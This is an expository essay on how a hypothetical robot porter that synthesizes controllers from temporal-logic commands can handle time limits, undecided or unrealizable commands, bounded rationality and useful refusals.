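Synthesis exposes unrealizable formulas but not trivial ones. Kouteili and colleagues saw both kinds of error in the 51 formulas that the general learner ATLAS inferred from examples. Twelve were unrealizable because each required the agent to cause something that only the environment controls, such as a request arriving. The other 39 were realizable but trivial, for example "this signal eventually comes on", so an agent that trusted every realizable formula would have accepted them all.

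Checking a controller against the agent's own formula doesn't solve the problem either, as the tests by Schmitt and colleagues showed. A better test of the alarm rule is to show the caretaker a trace in which the alarm sounds at step 5 and a door opens at step 6. The caretaker can see that this is wrong without reading any logic.

### Commands that use up the budget

An agent with a time limit needs a fallback for when the time runs out, and someone may want to trigger that fallback. The argument for this risk rests on the lower bound, not on any recorded attack. An attacker needs only one formula that the porter's own tool can't solve in time, such as the memory task or one of the public competition benchmarks.

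The attacker's gain depends on the fallback. If the porter locks both doors when time runs out, a visitor can shut everyone else out with one hard command. If it opens a door in case there is a fire, an intruder can walk in. If it keeps its prohibitions but drops its goals, a burglar can give it a hard command and then enter without the porter ringing the bell, because ringing the bell was a goal.

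An agent can also run out of time when no one is attacking it. Zhao and colleagues point out that LoopSkill may reach a short time limit while trying to find out whether a lost message arrived. An agent therefore can't tell from the timeout alone whether it has met a malicious command, an honest but difficult one, or a technical fault.

The porter can limit the damage by keeping its existing controller running while it works on the new command. If time runs out, it sets aside only that command and continues with its earlier orders, for which it already has a proof. The attacker wastes some computing time but doesn't change what the porter does at the doors. This protection fails if the porter first merges all its orders into one formula and discards the old controller, because a single hard command can then leave it without a strategy for any of them.

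## When should the agent compute, ask, act or refuse?

A porter robot that sets aside a hard command when time runs out still needs a rule for how much time to allow and what to do next. It can keep computing, ask the person who gave the command, act on a quick reading, or refuse. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied such choices since the 1950s as bounded rationality, or rational action by agents with limited time and computing power.

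### Stopping at "good enough"

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which criticised the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows the relevant facts and can calculate which available action is best. Simon proposed instead an agent that sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it, a strategy he later called satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it, without working out what every later buyer might pay. The seller raises the level if acceptable offers come easily and lowers it if none comes.

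Most synthesis tools satisfice, meaning they stop at the first correct controller they find, even if a better one exists. Satisficing is less useful when a command is still undecided, because the search has found no controller to accept. If the agent then lowers its aspiration level, it settles for a weaker instruction, which the speaker would have to accept.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon later distinguished two ways to judge a decision. An action is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A porter that guesses and happens to open the right door is substantively but not procedurally rational. While a command is undecided, the porter can judge its choice only by the procedural standard.

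### Plans that save deliberation

An agent can also save time by treating some questions as closed. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it does. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, but an override lets through those that look important enough to justify reconsidering the plan.

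Suppose the porter plans to keep door 2 shut all morning while painters work behind it. If a visitor asks it to hold door 2 open for ten minutes, the filter discards the request at once. If the smoke alarm rings, the override makes the porter reconsider its plan. If the override is too sensitive, the porter wastes time reconsidering good plans, and if it is not sensitive enough, the porter keeps following a bad one.

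The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it replaces. For commands in temporal logic, checking whether a new command is compatible with the porter's standing orders requires deciding realizability, the same problem the filter was meant to avoid. The filter therefore has to use a faster test, such as satisfiability, which catches only some of the conflicts.

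### What a minute of computing is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald put a value on deliberation itself in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Furcy (1999) summarises its first chapter as a proposal to redefine artificial intelligence as the design of agents that act optimally within their computational limits. At any moment, the agent has an action α that currently looks best. A computation S may lead it to prefer another action, α_S. If U is utility and C(S) is the cost of the time that S takes, the net value of the computation is

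V(S) = E[U(α_S)] − E[U(α)] − C(S)

The agent should compute while some available computation has a positive net value, and then act. A computation that can't change the agent's action is never worth running. Reasoning about which computations to run is called metareasoning.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The porter's quick reading of a command is wrong with probability 5%, and acting on a wrong reading costs 1,000. Asking the caretaker costs 10 and settles the matter. A minute of computing costs 2 and settles 80% of cases. The table gives the average cost of each policy, and repeats the calculation for a loss of only 40:

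| Policy | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| act on the quick reading | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 |
| ask at once | 10 | 10 |
| compute, then ask if unsettled | 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 | 4 |
| compute, then act if unsettled | 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12 | 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4 |

With these numbers, the porter should act at once if the possible loss is below 50. Between 50 and 200 it should compute first and act on the quick reading if the computation fails, and above 200 it should compute first and then ask.

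If the first minute fails, the porter can try a second, which costs 2 and, if it succeeds, saves the 10 for asking. The second minute is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. That chance usually falls as time passes. In the half-hour tests by Křetínský and colleagues, each tool found most of its solutions in the first ten seconds. This favours setting a short time limit and asking if it runs out.

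### What the calculation leaves out

The porter will rarely know these numbers, but sometimes a rough estimate is enough. If the loss is 1,000, computing and then asking is the best policy whenever the quick reading is wrong more than 1% of the time, so the porter doesn't need to know whether the rate is 2% or 20%.

A more serious problem is that the table assumes the quick reading is wrong equally often in settled and unsettled cases. Commands that are hard to work out are probably also easier to misread. If all the errors fall in the fifth of cases that computing leaves unsettled, the quick reading is wrong in one in four of those cases. Computing and then acting then has an expected loss of 2 + 0.2 × 250 = 52, slightly worse than acting without computing. The expected loss from computing and then asking is still 4. A porter whose computation has timed out should therefore trust its quick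 reading less than it did before.

Asking often can also make each question less useful. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention. A caretaker who is asked about every command may start approving commands without reading the questions. Each question is then as much of a burden as before, but the agent learns less from the answer.

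The caretaker can clear up an ambiguous order but probably can't tell whether a precise formula is realizable, so asking about that is unlikely to help. The porter should instead ask about something the caretaker does know, such as "May I assume that nobody blocks a doorway forever?" or "Is an answer within ten steps soon enough?" A yes to either may give the porter an easier formula.

Choosing the option with the lowest average loss can also lead an agent to break a prohibition. Suppose the computation fails, nobody is available to ask, and refusing means a loss of 100. Acting carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000, which averages to a loss of 50, so the agent would act. But if that 1,000 loss comes from having both doors open at once, the person who wrote "never" presumably meant to rule out that risk even when the odds are good. A designer can exclude such actions before the agent compares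 losses.

Estimating the numbers takes time too, and the agent would then have to decide how long to spend on the estimate. One practical answer is to make a rough guess and correct it later. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) argue that agents built on language models rarely consider how much effort a task needs. Their example is an agent told to give one email link on a web page the same icon as another. Even after editing the same site many times, it may spend several minutes rereading files before it changes two lines. Their method estimates the scope of a task, carries out the smallest plan that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. Both this method and the strongest baseline succeeded on all 121 simulated edits, but the method's cost was 85% lower. In a test on a real software library, agents using GPT-4o also read more than they needed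 to, though the problem was milder.

That method suits software because an agent can undo an edit that fails its test, whereas a porter can't undo letting somebody through a door. The porter can still try its fastest solver first and use a slower one only if that fails, as long as it checks the resulting controller before moving any doors.

### Choosing the best program

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that theorists had been optimising the wrong thing. They compared four standards of rationality:

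| Standard | What the agent must do | The porter with an undecided command |
|---|---|---|
| perfect rationality | take the best action at every instant | impossible, because computing takes time |
| calculative rationality | eventually return what was the best action when it started | an exact synthesis tool, whose answer may come after the visitor has left |
| metalevel rationality | choose the best combination of computing and acting for each decision | the porter must first solve the problem of what to compute, which is often harder |
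| bounded optimality | run the best program that its machine can run | the program may get this command wrong and still be the best one |

A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but, in Russell and Subramanian's example, may take 10^50 times too long. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where V is the value the program achieves in the range of environments E. Designers control programs, while the individual decisions come from running them.

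This removes the regress about estimates, at least for the robot porter. The designer can work out the trade-offs once, using thousands of sample commands, and give it a fixed rule such as "compute for ten seconds, then ask, and if nobody answers, continue with the current orders". The porter then spends no time on metareasoning.

Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, and illustrated the results with a model of an automated mail sorter. Sanmay Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but raises two difficulties. The best program depends on the set of problems the agent will meet, and it isn't clear how to choose that set. Even for a given set, finding the best program is typically intractable. Both difficulties apply to the porter. A designer can still compare two programs on a sample of commands and keep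 the better one, though it may not be the best possible.

### Results that improve with time

A designer who doesn't know how long visitors will wait can use an anytime algorithm, an idea that Russell and Subramanian credit to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy. The algorithm returns better results the longer it runs, and the agent can interrupt it and use the latest result. Its performance profile, a curve of quality against running time, helps the agent decide when a better result is no longer worth the wait.

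Some algorithms give a result only if they know their deadline when they start. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how an agent can use them when it doesn't know the deadline. The agent runs the algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the last completed run. The worst time to be interrupted is just before a run ends. Just before 15 seconds, for example, the 8-second run is unfinished, so the agent has to use the result of the 4-second run. That run took roughly a quarter of the total time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the loss. Russell and Subramanian use this construction to build programs that are close to optimal, in this sense, whatever the deadline.

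Anytime methods are hard to apply to realizability because the answer is yes or no. A solver that needs 60 seconds may have no usable result after 59. The designer can create useful intermediate results by splitting the command into parts. The porter might first compute a controller that obeys all its prohibitions, then one that also answers door 1, and finally one that answers both doors. If someone interrupts the porter, it can use the last controller it finished. The prohibitions all come first because a controller that obeys nine out of ten is no use as a fallback if the tenth is the ban on opening both doors.

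### How to refuse usefully

If the porter has proved that it can't obey, a plain "no" leaves the speaker to guess which order is at fault. The porter can narrow down the possibilities by reporting an unrealizable core, which is a set of guarantees that no strategy can fulfil together, though some strategy can fulfil the rest if any one is removed.

Suppose the porter must answer door 1, answer door 2, and keep both doors shut while the caretaker's switch is off. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* identifies two cores in an equivalent specification for an arbiter. Each pairs the switch rule with the duty at one door. A caretaker who sees only the core for door 1 may cancel that duty, but the instruction will still be unrealizable because the other core remains. Only the switch rule belongs to both cores, so it is the only single rule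 whose removal makes the instruction realizable.

The simplest way to find a core is to remove one guarantee at a time and test whether the rest are still unrealizable. If they are, the guarantee stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. This works because adding guarantees never makes an unrealizable specification realizable. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) present faster methods for GR(1), including one that finds every core. Their running example is a short specification for a lift with three floors, which has six cores. In one of them, the lift starts on floor 1, must not go up unless somebody has called it, and must visit floor 2 again and again. If nobody ever calls, it can never leave floor 1. The rule against going up without a call is in all six cores. Most of the specifications they tested had more than one core, so a tool that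 reports just one will often give an incomplete explanation.

Cores can also help with an undecided command. Maoz and Shalom note that realizability tests are typically much faster with fewer recurring goals, so a porter that ran out of time testing all its orders together may still be able to prove that a few of them conflict. If it runs out of time again while narrowing these down, it can report the smallest conflicting set it has found and say that some of the orders in it may not contribute to the conflict.

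The speaker also needs the explanation in ordinary language. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that does this for a robot assistant in a hospital. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version. It records which sentence produced each part of the formula, so it can trace a core back to the user's words.

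In one test, the robot has four orders: start in the central hall, always keep the camera on, never use the camera in a restricted area, and avoid the lounge. The hall is restricted, so the robot can't obey them all. The system lists all four orders as the cause. It includes the order to avoid the lounge because, without it, the robot could switch on the camera while moving straight into the lounge, where filming is allowed.

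Other commands are impossible only in some situations. "Follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" conflict if the user walks into the kitchen. For these, the system offers a game in which the user controls the robot and the program controls the environment. The program puts the person being followed in the kitchen, and when the user tries to move the robot there, the program identifies the command that forbids it.

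A counterstrategy can be too large to read, so Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of events that defeats every possible response. Their method asks a solver whether there are inputs for k steps such that, for all outputs, the specification fails, and tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the porter must answer in the same step and never open both doors, one step is enough: "Both visitors press at once." The length of the explanation depends on the instruction:

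- For "open door 1 exactly when a request will come at the next step", no single sequence works, because the porter could happen to act correctly on it. Two are enough, one with a request at step 1 and one without.
- If the porter has to predict correctly only once, F(g1 ↔ X r1), no finite list works. After enough steps, the porter could tell which listed sequence was unfolding and predict the next request from it. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* uses this argument. The explanation then has to be a rule, such as "the visitor looks at the door and does the opposite".

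There is less evidence on whether such explanations help people. In Lignos and colleagues' user study, the system correctly interpreted 526 of 559 commands from inexperienced users, but the study didn't test the explanations of impossible tasks. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (2023) tested a related kind of explanation, for errors found by a model checker. Four of 13 participants identified all the inconsistent specifications from the checker's raw output, and nine did so from the explanation. Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

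How much the porter should say depends on the command. Walker's *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* analysed calls to a personal finance radio programme and found that about 12% of utterances repeated or spelled out something already said or implied. In simulations, such redundancy was inefficient for simple tasks that tolerated errors, but effective for those that required complex inferences or didn't tolerate errors. By that standard, the porter needn't repeat "open door 1" back to a visitor, but should repeat back an order about the fire alarm.

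### Is intractability an excuse?

Many philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Stenseke asks what computational limits imply for such principles. In one example, a diner wants the best salad from 30 ingredients. If ingredients can clash, the diner has to compare more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. After examining theories based on consequences, duties and virtues, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Complexity could also limit which problems we can reasonably expect a follower of a moral theory to solve.

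This supports a limited excuse for the porter. No program can decide every command quickly, so the porter isn't at fault merely for leaving some undecided. But the lower bound doesn't show that any particular command was one of the hard ones, and the excuse covers only the failure to answer. A cook who can't find the best of a billion salads can still leave out the peanuts for a guest with an allergy. Similarly, a porter that can't decide a command can usually still keep its prohibitions and say that it has no answer yet.

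The remaining responsibility falls mainly on the designers, because they choose the program, including its time limit and its fallback. Bounded optimality gives them a partial defence. If a visitor is hurt because the robot porter misread one command in ten thousand, the designers may be able to show that no program it could run would have done better overall. Russell and Subramanian compare this way of judging programs to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies instead of single acts. The designers could use this defence against a charge of negligence, but it doesn't determine who should compensate the visitor.

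Designers could also be required to limit the commands the porter accepts. AI researchers had a similar dispute decades ago about languages for representing knowledge. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman proposed restricting such languages so that a system could always answer correctly and in time. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil replied that the restrictions made the languages too weak for general use, and that worst-case running time was a poor measure of a system's usefulness.

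A porter that accepts only GR(1) commands will reject some that a general tool could settle in a second, and people will have to reword them, perhaps changing their meaning. A porter that accepts every command lets any visitor use up its computing time. A reasonable compromise is to consider any command within a time limit but promise to obey only after a controller has passed its check. The case for a restricted language is strongest where strangers give the orders and there is no safe way to wait, as in an airlock with people inside.
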